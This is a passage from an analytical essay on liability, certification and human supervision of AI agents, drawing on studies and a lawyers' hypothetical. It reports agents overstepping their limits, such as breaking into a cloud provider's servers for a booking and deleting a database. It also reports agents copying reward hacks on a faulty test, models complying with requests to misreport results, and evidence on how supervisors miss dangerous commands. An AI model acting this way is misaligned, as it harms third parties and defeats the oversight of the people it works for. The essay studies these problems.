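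AIUC has more conflicts of interest than most certifiers. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Its founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. That would be convincing if AIUC paid the claims itself, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that it earns commission from a partner insurer and does not carry the full risk. It therefore earns more by selling more policies, although the partner could eventually drop it after a run of bad claims.

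SB 813 requires the state to consider whether an IVO avoids fees that depend on the result of its assessment. Avoiding such fees would prevent the crudest abuse, but an assessor on a fixed fee still wants repeat business. The FRONTIER Act is stricter, as an IVO would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified proved unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Germer (2026) objects in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill still lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

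The June draft had a different weakness, in that it would have made IVOs immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Some protection is reasonable, since few assessors would risk a billion-dollar claim for an ordinary fee, but a cap on their liability would give them more reason to be careful than immunity would.

There is good evidence that changing who pays the assessor can help. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could similarly collect a fee from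 each provider and choose the assessor itself.

### Missing evidence

No published study appears to compare how often certified and uncertified agents cause harm, or to show that certified managers or organisations have fewer incidents. So far, the schemes can offer only a description of their tests and, for AIUC-1, the results for particular agents.

This is partly because the certificates are new and partly because such a study would have to be large. If 2% of uncertified agents cause an insurance claim each year and certification halves that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate. The British government reports that organisations with the controls in its basic cybersecurity certificate, Cyber Essentials, make 92% fewer claims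 on their cyber insurance. That is encouraging, but many of them were probably more careful to begin with.

Insurers are in the best position to find out whether certified agents cause fewer losses, because they will see claims involving both certified and uncertified agents. Until insurers publish that claims data, buyers can reasonably treat a certificate as evidence that someone tested the agent, and legislators should hesitate to make certification compulsory for everyone.

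### People shut out of work

A compulsory licence would cost more than its fee. If 10 million people each spent eight hours on the course and their time was worth £20 an hour, the total cost of their time would be £1.6 billion. Some people would avoid the licence by using foreign or unlicensed tools, which might be less safe. Licence holders and course sellers would also have an interest in strict requirements, as the professions do.

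Supporters of the driver's licence want to keep it cheap and available online for this reason. Free training would also help. Interface describes a British programme that aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 and offers free short courses leading to a government-backed digital badge. But a cheap and easy test would keep out fewer careless users. A harder test might be justified for a few dangerous tasks, but many of those already require a professional licence. For Price's donor database, the charity would do better to test her on 100 old merges before giving her the job.

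## Whether people can supervise agents well enough to be held responsible

Hannah Price might do well on a test of 100 old merges and still miss mistakes after a year of approving merges every Friday afternoon. If most careful people would miss them too, it seems unfair to hold her responsible. Views that rely on users or trained professionals therefore depend on people being reasonably good at supervising agents. If people aren't, the case for putting the burden on builders is stronger.

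Experiments published in 2026 suggest that people are bad at approving a long series of small actions. They do better, though far from perfectly, when they know the subject well and have just had a reason to be suspicious.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Its answer was close enough to the correct one to pass the test, but when the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. With a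 different fly, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

A supervisor who checked only the final numbers would have approved this work. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four conditions:

- **Knowledge:** the supervisor understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** she can see and interpret its steps as well as its results.
- **Control:** she can limit what it does.
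- **Intervention:** she can step in before a small error becomes a serious one.

A dental receptionist, for example, would need to know that her scheduling agent can overlook free-text notes. She would also need to see the note about the swollen jaw, be able to stop the agent from moving urgent patients, and act before it texts them. If she couldn't see the note, she would have no reason to pause the agent. But Passi and Singh find that builders mostly offer ways to intervene, such as a pause button or a request for approval, and do less to help people understand and observe agents.

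Checking afterwards can uncover a shortcut like the one with the fly, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent. Checking can also take longer than the task itself. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about where US presidents were born.

Watching an agent live lets a person step in before it's too late, but agents work faster than people can read. The laboratory's lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, used a simple graph as a quick check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the line showing one leg's position should rise as the other's falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. But the graph can still look normal if the agent has shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen when it moves data between a program that counts from zero and one that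 counts from one.

Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The laboratory's team debated how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. A short prompt leaves the agent more room to misunderstand the task, while a prompt that spells out every step takes so much work to write that delegating is less worthwhile.

The fieldwork shows how a correct answer can conceal a mistake, but not how often this happens. The team was also testing the agents rather than relying on them to meet a deadline, and it examined their records after each run instead of watching continuously. People in a busy office would probably find supervision harder than these scientists did.

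### Blame without control

Passi and Singh warn that users of agents risk ending up in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Blaming the user protects the technology and the company behind it, the way a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

People in a moral crumple zone can still deserve some of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. The safety operator had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed her inattention, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator was careless, but Uber had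 given her a job that people do badly and had done little to help her with it.

Supervising agents may also make people worse at it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents. A programmer who no longer writes code, for instance, may find it harder to notice a mistake in an agent's code. The paper recommends that developers build in pauses at important points, and that deployers rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and keep them in practice.

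Their position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about older kinds of automation. It gives good reason to expect skills to decline, but it doesn't measure this in people who have supervised agents for years. If they are right, an employer who blames a supervisor for her rusty skills may be blaming her for something the job caused.

### What users do with approval requests

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise agents in their ordinary work. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

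That is plausible, but the data don't show that the monitoring works. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither reason necessarily involves danger. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more help, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures on approvals and interruptions come from one product that people use mostly for programming, where results are relatively easy to test.

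Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests probably concern harmless commands, so this doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

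An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943.

This is strong evidence that frequent approval requests protect people poorly, but the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than people working on their own files, and Anthropic published the results to support making the automated check its default. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant approval doesn't work. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have passed the automated check, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have dealt with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files (Willison, 2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes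 changes to live systems.

### Mistakes that look right

Many of an agent's mistakes are harder to spot than a dangerous command, which is at least visible to someone who reads it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six small tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

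Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. If this holds for other work, employers should choose supervisors for their knowledge of the job rather than for their experience with agents or a certificate in managing them.

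Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the mistake, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it. The longer times include fixing the mistake, so they don't prove that slower checking works better. The evidence that people can improve is stronger. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Both feedback and practice may have helped.

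Participants' alertness may not last long, however. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. The samples are small, and some tasks were harder than others, but Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, even with a person supervising.

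The researchers then designed a display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have failed to detect a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, a builder shouldn't assume that a display makes supervision safer just because users like it and finish sooner.

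### How many actions one person can review

Suppose an online shop's agent takes 500 actions a day, seven days a week, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each action needs four hours and ten minutes a day. The agent attempts about 3.5 harmful actions a week. About one a week gets through if she catches 70% of them, and about three if she catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

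She could instead review only the actions that nobody can undo. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That would be four actions a day in this example. The table is based on the assumption that these four are no more likely to be harmful than the rest.

| What she reviews | Time per day | Harmful actions that get through | Irreversible ones among them |
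|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 actions, catching 70% | 4 hours 10 minutes | About 1 a week | About 1 every 2 years |
| All 500 actions, catching 13.6% | 4 hours 10 minutes | About 3 a week | About 1 every 10 months |
| The 4 irreversible actions for 30 seconds each, catching 70% | 2 minutes | About 3.5 a week | About 1 every 2 years |
| The 4 irreversible actions for 5 minutes each, catching 90% | 20 minutes | About 3.5 a week | About 1 every 7 years |

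Selective review saves nearly all of her time without letting through more irreversible harm. She can spend some of that time carefully checking the actions that matter. The 90% is an assumption, but a person who makes four decisions a day is much more likely to stay alert than one who makes 500.

The drawback is that more reversible mistakes get through, and they can only be reversed if someone notices them in time. If Price's agent merges a father's record with his son's, the charity can restore both from a copy of the database, unless it deleted the copy before anyone complained. The shop would therefore need to keep backups and regularly check a sample of the agent's work.

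The saving also depends on the job. Almost half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, where people can undo much of the work. Anthropic's own model judged which actions were irreversible. An agent that mainly answers customers might send 100 emails a day. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes, which is manageable, but spending five minutes on each would take more than eight hours.

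Someone must also identify the irreversible actions in advance. PocketOS's founder didn't know that the token his agent found could delete a database, so he couldn't have listed that deletion as requiring approval. The builders of the agent and its tools are usually better placed to draw up such a list than the person using them.

### Cheating that spreads after a reviewer rejects it

A supervisor might catch a bad action and still not stop the problem, because other agents may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents working on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents in a team saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated.

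Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one that the record showed the reviewer had rejected. One likely explanation is that the agents could still learn from the record how to pass the test, when every honest solution they tried had failed.

Warnings worked much better. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after an honest agent posted one, and 2 did after a second. But warnings helped less once the record showed the cheat as accepted. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

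The reviewer in this experiment was software, but a human supervisor who rejected the same code would leave the same example in the record. She would probably also have to remove the example, warn the other agents and get the test fixed. The experiments covered only programming with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't measure how often cheating spreads this way at work. But they show that catching most cheats isn't enough when agents learn from each other's work. It would be unfair to blame a supervisor for the spread of cheating if she caught every cheat she saw and had no control over what the agents shared.

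### Vague instructions and dishonesty

Some people may prefer not to know exactly what an agent does for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) asked people to report the results of ten die rolls that only they could see. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest.

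Others delegated the reporting to a machine. About 75% of them were honest when they had to specify what the machine should report for each number. That share fell to about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were similar in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate.

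Köbis and colleagues think people feel less dishonest if they can profit from a lie without spelling it out. This explanation is an inference, because the experiments measured what people did, not how responsible they felt, but it fits the results well.

Most people direct today's agents with written instructions, which produced less dishonesty than the dial. About a quarter of participants who wrote instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask machines for more of it than they asked people. But the machines complied much more often. When participants asked for full cheating, three of the four AI models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. Many human assistants refused, even though they would have earned money by complying. Explicitly banning misreporting of the rolls reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it. These models are now old, and newer ones may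 refuse more often.

This is a good reason not to excuse people just because their instructions were vague. A shop owner who tells an agent to cut refunds "however you can" and never asks how it did should be held no less responsible than one who orders it to reject valid claims. It is also a reason to have limits that the user can't switch off. Asking the owner to confirm each rejected refund wouldn't protect customers if the owner wanted to reject valid claims.

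### When supervision can work

Defenders of supervision can reply that approving every action is not a sensible way to supervise anyone. A good manager agrees on a plan with a new employee, limits what the employee can do, and checks the important results. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that 17 experienced software developers supervised agents in a similar way. The developers rarely watched the agents live, and put most of their effort into setting limits, planning the work with the agent, dividing it into small tasks and reviewing the result.

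The developers also adjusted their checking to the risk. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. But some took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests, which is how people missed the hidden mistakes in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The interviews support the claim that skilled people can supervise agents without watching them constantly, but they don't show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so they had more resources than most users.

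People seem to take plans more seriously than individual commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. This doesn't prove that they reject the right plans. Still, a plan is easier to understand than a series of separate commands, and users see it before the agent has done anything. A charity might get more protection by asking Price to approve the rules for merging records than by asking her to approve 600 merges.

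The evidence on setting limits beforehand is mixed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved or denied each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

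Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or about 40%, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. "Never" rules blocked every action they covered, but people chose them only 16 times.

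These results count against giving users a page of settings and expecting them to protect themselves. They count less against firm limits, which worked when people chose them. Some participants may have wanted a lounge pass, so approving it wasn't necessarily a mistake. No real money or messages were at stake. Yan also added people to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. A builder could make "never" the default for actions such as reading private messages, so that the user would have to decide to allow them.

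Even a deployer that wants to supervise agents properly may struggle to find out how. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public research papers, technical guides and other documents about agents. Records of an agent's actions were clearly visible in 37, but only 6 were clear about where a person or a rule could stop the agent, and only 2 about how to recover from a mistake. Builders may have controls that they don't describe in public, but deployers can't plan their supervision around controls they don't know about.

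Codes of practice often ask for human approval of important actions, which the evidence supports more than approval of every action. Anthropic recommends that regulators not require people to approve every action. It has an interest in this advice because it sells agents, but its testers' poor performance suggests that under such a rule people would mostly click to approve without properly reviewing the action. Regulators could instead ask a deployer to show that its supervisors catch mistakes.

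Deployers can measure how well a supervisor catches mistakes by planting some. Airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them, and Anthropic's study used much the same method. Price's charity could occasionally add a harmless, deliberately wrong merge to the list she approves. If she catches 19 out of 20, the approval step is useful, and it would be fair to ask her to explain a bad merge she had time to check. If she catches 3 out of 20, the charity should first find out whether she has too many merges to review, can't see the dates of birth or needs more training. Once the charity knows that, it can't reasonably keep the approval step unchanged and blame her for the next mistake.

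## Who should bear the loss when everyone took reasonable care

It would be unfair to call a supervisor careless for missing one in 20 of an agent's mistakes. The companies that built the agent may also have tested it thoroughly. If a missed mistake costs a stranger $100,000, someone has to bear that loss even though nobody did anything wrong.

IMDA's working group of Singapore lawyers invented a case to find out how the law would deal with this.

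### Alice's midnight booking

Alice uses an AI personal assistant from Company Y that can operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. In its terms, Y allows everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings and forbids illegal ones. Y also warns that the agent may act unexpectedly, and makes users responsible for what it does.

Alice gives the agent a secure link to a document containing her name, phone number and credit card details, with a payment limit. With each new task, she tells it to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact step she hasn't explicitly authorised, such as buying something.

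One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class. Booking opens at midnight, when she is asleep. The agent needs her document, but Z, the cloud company that stores it, is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers, although Z has the standard security for its industry. The break-in keeps Z offline longer, which costs Z money. It also makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

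The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the break-in a high-impact action and would normally have consulted Alice. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. Z and its customers want compensation.

### Negligence, party by party

The claimants must first show that each defendant owed them a duty of care. In Singapore this requires foreseeable harm and a close enough relationship (proximity), and a court can still refuse to recognise a duty for policy reasons. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. Proximity is harder to show, because Company Y has no dealings with Z's customers, and if it owes them a duty, it arguably owes one to everyone. But Y intends people to use its agent widely, and some members thought a company's control over an agent brings it closer to the agent's potential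 victims.

The next question is whether anyone fell below the standard of care. The group listed what each party controlled and what care might have required. The last column is an assessment of how strong a claim would be on these facts.

| Party | What reasonable care might require | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing how it tends to fail | Depends on its training, tests and warnings |
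| Maker of the browser tool | A tool that works, perhaps with known harmful sites blocked | Weak, because the tool did what the agent told it to |
| Company Y | Testing whether the agent disobeys or breaks the law; adding safeguards and approval steps; disclosing the remaining risks | Stronger if only Alice's written instruction stood between the agent and a break-in |
| Alice | Sensible instructions and perhaps some monitoring | Weak, because she told the agent to ask |
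| Z | Standard security, and possibly measures to keep agents out | None if its security was adequate; otherwise it might recover less and owe its customers money |
| Z's customers | Nothing beyond choosing where to store their documents | None |

Because Y marketed the agent to the general public, the group suggested judging Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. A court could still expect more of a programmer, just as company law can expect more of executive directors than of non-executive ones. Alice seems to have met this standard. She could have stayed up to watch the agent, but an assistant that needs constant watching isn't much use, and the group questioned whether users should have to supervise one that closely.

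The standard of reasonable care may rise. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence is hard to apply to users because they often can't foresee what an agent will do, but that this could change as the dangers become better known. If agents become notorious for breaking into websites to get bookings, reasonable care might require users to choose one that can't.

Z and its customers must also prove that a party's carelessness caused their losses. If they argued that Alice's instruction was too vague, she could point to the agent's reasoning, which suggests that it understood the instruction and disregarded it. So a clearer instruction might have made no difference, although an agent's account of its reasoning isn't always reliable.

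Finally, the loss must not be too remote, which means the type of harm must have been reasonably foreseeable. The group thought a break-in was arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant that handles daily chores. Some members replied that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, so unexpected behavior is foreseeable. Taken literally, this argument would make every kind of harm foreseeable, and the test would no longer limit liability.

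But the group finished its discussions in May 2026, before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. After that incident, and the alleged hacking of an Australian fitness class's booking system, a company selling a similar assistant would find it much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in.

The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if Alice and each company took reasonable care. In that case, a negligence claim would fail, and Z and its customers would bear their own losses.

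English law could lead to the same result. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, said in a statement on AI harm that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that the panel considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), strict liability for defective products probably covers AI mainly when it is part of a physical product. In other cases, if no one was at fault, the person harmed bears the loss.

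### Paying without proof of fault

Under strict liability, Z and its customers wouldn't have to show who was careless. The group considered making a defined set of companies liable together, such as the model developer, the agent provider and any deployer. The claimants could sue any of them, and the companies would then divide the damages among themselves in contribution proceedings, partly according to how much control each had.

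These proceedings could take years, so the law might name one company that must pay first. Suppose Z lost $80,000 and its customers lost $20,000. Company Y pays them the full $100,000 and then claims against the model developer. If a court decides that the developer should bear 40%, Y gets back $40,000. If the developer has gone bankrupt, Y gets nothing back, but Z and its customers keep their compensation.

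The group suggested choosing the first payer by financial strength or by closeness to the incident, but these criteria can conflict. In Alice's case, Y is closest to the incident, but if Y is a small start-up, only the model developer may be able to cover the loss.

The members disagreed about whether strict liability suits agents. Supporters said that it would compensate victims without making them work out whether training, design or use caused the harm, and would encourage companies to build safeguards and limit their agents' purposes. Opponents noted that the law has traditionally reserved strict liability for defective products and dangerous activities. Some members saw an agent's unexpected behaviour as similar to water escaping from a reservoir, as in *Rylands v Fletcher*, but others hesitated to call agents dangerous. Opponents also feared that companies would avoid some markets if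 they faced unlimited claims, and that users would become careless.

Another objection was that strict liability treats a company that invests in testing the same as one that doesn't. This is true of a single accident, but a company whose agent causes a quarter as many accidents pays about a quarter as much compensation. Some members answered instead that even careful companies knew their agents were unpredictable when they released them.

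The paper doesn't attribute these opinions to individual members, who included lawyers from OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as academics and private practitioners. It makes no recommendation, but it lists several compromises that would have very different effects in Alice's case:

- **High-risk uses only:** booking a class is hardly high-risk, so Z and its customers would probably get nothing.
- **A cap on the amount:** they would share a limited sum.
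- **A limit by distance:** a "one-hop" rule might cover Z, whose servers the agent entered, but not the customers who later lost money to identity thieves.
- **Consumer cases only:** Alice is a consumer, so the rule would apply if it depended on who was using the agent. If it depended on who suffered the loss, Z would be excluded.
- **Presumptions:** the claimants would still need to show fault, but the companies would have to disprove some of it.

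The first option shows why it is risky to judge an agent only by its task. The class was harmless, and the danger came from what the agent could do to get Alice a place.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists usually want the law to encourage precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. American courts have a version of this principle from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies his formula to AI agents and counts human oversight and limits on recruiting other agents as burdens.

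Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a stranger a $100,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $2,000 a year. Monitoring the agent would cost the user $3,000 a year and halve the chance, saving only $1,000 in expected losses, so she isn't careless if she doesn't do it. The agent provider could add a confirmation step for $200 a year, which would cut the chance by three quarters and save $1,500, so a provider that doesn't add it is careless.

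Once the provider adds the step, the chance of a loss falls to 0.5% and the expected loss to $500. More monitoring would cost $3,000 and reduce the expected loss by only $250. Everyone has now taken reasonable care, but the expected loss of $500 remains, and the liability rule determines who bears it.

| Rule | Does the provider add the step? | Who bears the remaining $500? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Probably not | The victim, whose expected loss stays at the full $2,000 |
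| Negligence | Yes, to avoid being liable | The victim |
| Strict liability for the provider | Yes, because $200 saves it $1,500 | The provider, which can raise its price |
| Strict liability for the user | Yes, if she understands the risk and will pay more for a safer agent | The user |
| Strict liability for the provider, capped at $60,000 | Yes, because $200 saves it $900 | The provider bears $300 and the victim $200 |

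Negligence and strict liability for the provider therefore lead to the same precaution and the same total cost of $700. They differ in who pays, which matters a lot to a stranger who never chose to use the agent. A cap that is too low could also discourage the precaution. With a cap of $10,000, the precaution would save the provider only $150 in compensation, so the provider would have no financial reason to spend $200 on it.

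Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that negligence encourages a company to be careful but may not discourage it from doing too much of a risky activity. Suppose the agent is worth $600 a year to its user, and the provider's only cost is $200 for the confirmation step. Under negligence, the provider could sell it for $300, and both would be better off. But strangers would bear $500 in expected losses, so the agent would do more harm than good overall. Under strict liability, the provider would have to charge at least $700, and the user wouldn't buy it.

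The answer changes if the user can halve the chance by spending $50 to restrict the agent's access. This would reduce the expected loss by $1,000 on its own, and still by $250 after the provider adds the confirmation step. Both precautions are worth taking, so the user and the provider are each careless if they do nothing. If both act, the remaining expected loss is $250, which falls on the victim under negligence and on the provider if the provider is strictly liable.

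Strict liability would then need an exception. If the provider always paid in full, the user would have no financial reason to spend the $50, and the provider's expected bill would rise by $250. The provider could instead compensate the stranger and recover a share from the careless user. Herbosch similarly recommends reducing compensation for users whose own carelessness contributed to their harm.

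Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that this kind of reasoning generally favours making AI providers liable, because users may be unable to recognise a defect or change how the agent works. Their argument is convincing in Alice's case, but the $50 example shows that who should be liable depends on the precaution. Because providers can't predict every use, Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users divide the risk by contract once courts and legislators have clarified who is liable when there is no contract. This could work for Alice and Company Y, at least if Alice had any bargaining power, but it wouldn't help Z's customers, who aren't party to the contract.

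Courts rarely have such neat figures. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that an agent's own risk assessments could provide some of them. The agent in Alice's case rated the break-in as high-impact, which might help show that the system could recognise the danger. But it would be unwise to treat an agent's guess as a measured probability.

### Proving what caused the harm

A claimant usually has to show that the loss more likely than not wouldn't have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This can be hard even if everyone agrees the defendant was careless, because a well-trained agent sometimes makes the same mistake as a badly trained one.

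In the example above, the confirmation step would prevent three out of four losses. If a provider left it out and a loss occurred, there is a 75% chance that the step would have prevented it, so the claimant wins and recovers the full $100,000. But the user's $50 restriction would prevent only one loss in two. If she skipped it and a loss occurred, the chance that it would have prevented the loss is exactly 50%, which isn't "more likely than not". She pays nothing despite her carelessness, so she has little financial reason to be more careful next time.

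Medical cases raise the same problem, since a patient might have died even with proper treatment. Some courts award compensation for the "loss of a chance" of a better outcome. Herbosch would extend this approach to AI agents. The user would then owe half the loss, or $50,000, so spending $50 on the restriction would be well worth it.

The percentages are the hardest part to obtain. Some members of IMDA's group thought it might be nearly impossible to find out what went wrong inside a model. An expert can examine ordinary code line by line, but nobody can say exactly how many examples a model needs for proper training or how varied they must be. Others replied that courts often deal with incomplete evidence and can divide responsibility between several careless parties. The UK panel also thinks the problem of opacity isn't necessarily unique to AI.

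One practical approach would be to run the same agent through the same situation hundreds of times, with and without the missing safeguard, and compare how often it causes harm. The test would require a record of the exact model version, instructions and tools, because the provider may have changed them by the time the case goes to trial.

### What logs can settle

A good log shows what the user asked for, what the agent did and whether anyone approved it. Yao proposes four questions that a court could answer from such a log. In Alice's case, the answers are fairly clear:

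1. **Did a person set a goal?** Yes, Alice asked for a place in the class.
2. **Do the agent's steps connect that goal to the harm?** Yes, the agent broke in to get the details it needed for the booking.
3. **Did the harmful step fall within the agent's permissions?** No. It could open one document, not enter Z's servers by force.
4. **Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation?** Yes.

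Yao would treat this, like the Davos sponsorship, as an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised goal, so the company that failed to restrain the agent would generally be liable. If the agent had instead used Z's servers to mine cryptocurrency, the log would contain nothing connecting the mining to the class. Yao compares an agent that does this to an employee who abandons his job to pursue his own ends, and would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

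The distinction helps protect Alice, but it matters less to Z, which has lost the same amount either way. It would be odd for Z to have a stronger claim because the agent forgot about the class.

Logs can show that the agent never asked Alice for permission, but they can't reliably show why it didn't, or whether better training would have made it ask. They also don't determine how much care the law should expect. The companies that Z wants to sue usually hold the logs, which is why some lawyers favour a duty to keep them. Herbosch argues that keeping logs should count as part of reasonable care.

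### Chains of agents with different owners

Fault is harder to prove when one agent recruits others. Suppose Alice's assistant passes the job to a second company's booking agent, asking for "any available option". The booking agent treats this as permission to spend money and asks a third company's payment agent to buy a $2,000 annual membership, because members can book early. The payment agent makes the purchase as if the booking agent had checked with Alice. Each company can plausibly argue that its own agent did what it was supposed to do.

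In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan explains why existing doctrines fit this badly. Product liability rules for companies that assemble goods from other companies' parts depend on someone having chosen the parts in advance, but here software chose them while it was working. An employer's liability depends on identifying who authorised the work, and nobody authorised this combination of agents. A court can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but it needs evidence of what each contributed. California's AB 316 prevents all three companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't determine how to divide the loss between them.

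The law on supervision may help a little. Gabison and Xian distinguish between carelessly choosing an agent and carelessly supervising one. They think that if Alice's assistant chooses a bad booking agent, a claim against whoever delegated the task is more likely to be about supervision. But Alice can hardly supervise an agent she doesn't know exists.

Contracts between the three companies could settle how they share the cost. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the UK panel left open how such contracts would interact with negligence, agency and vicarious liability when several agents are involved.

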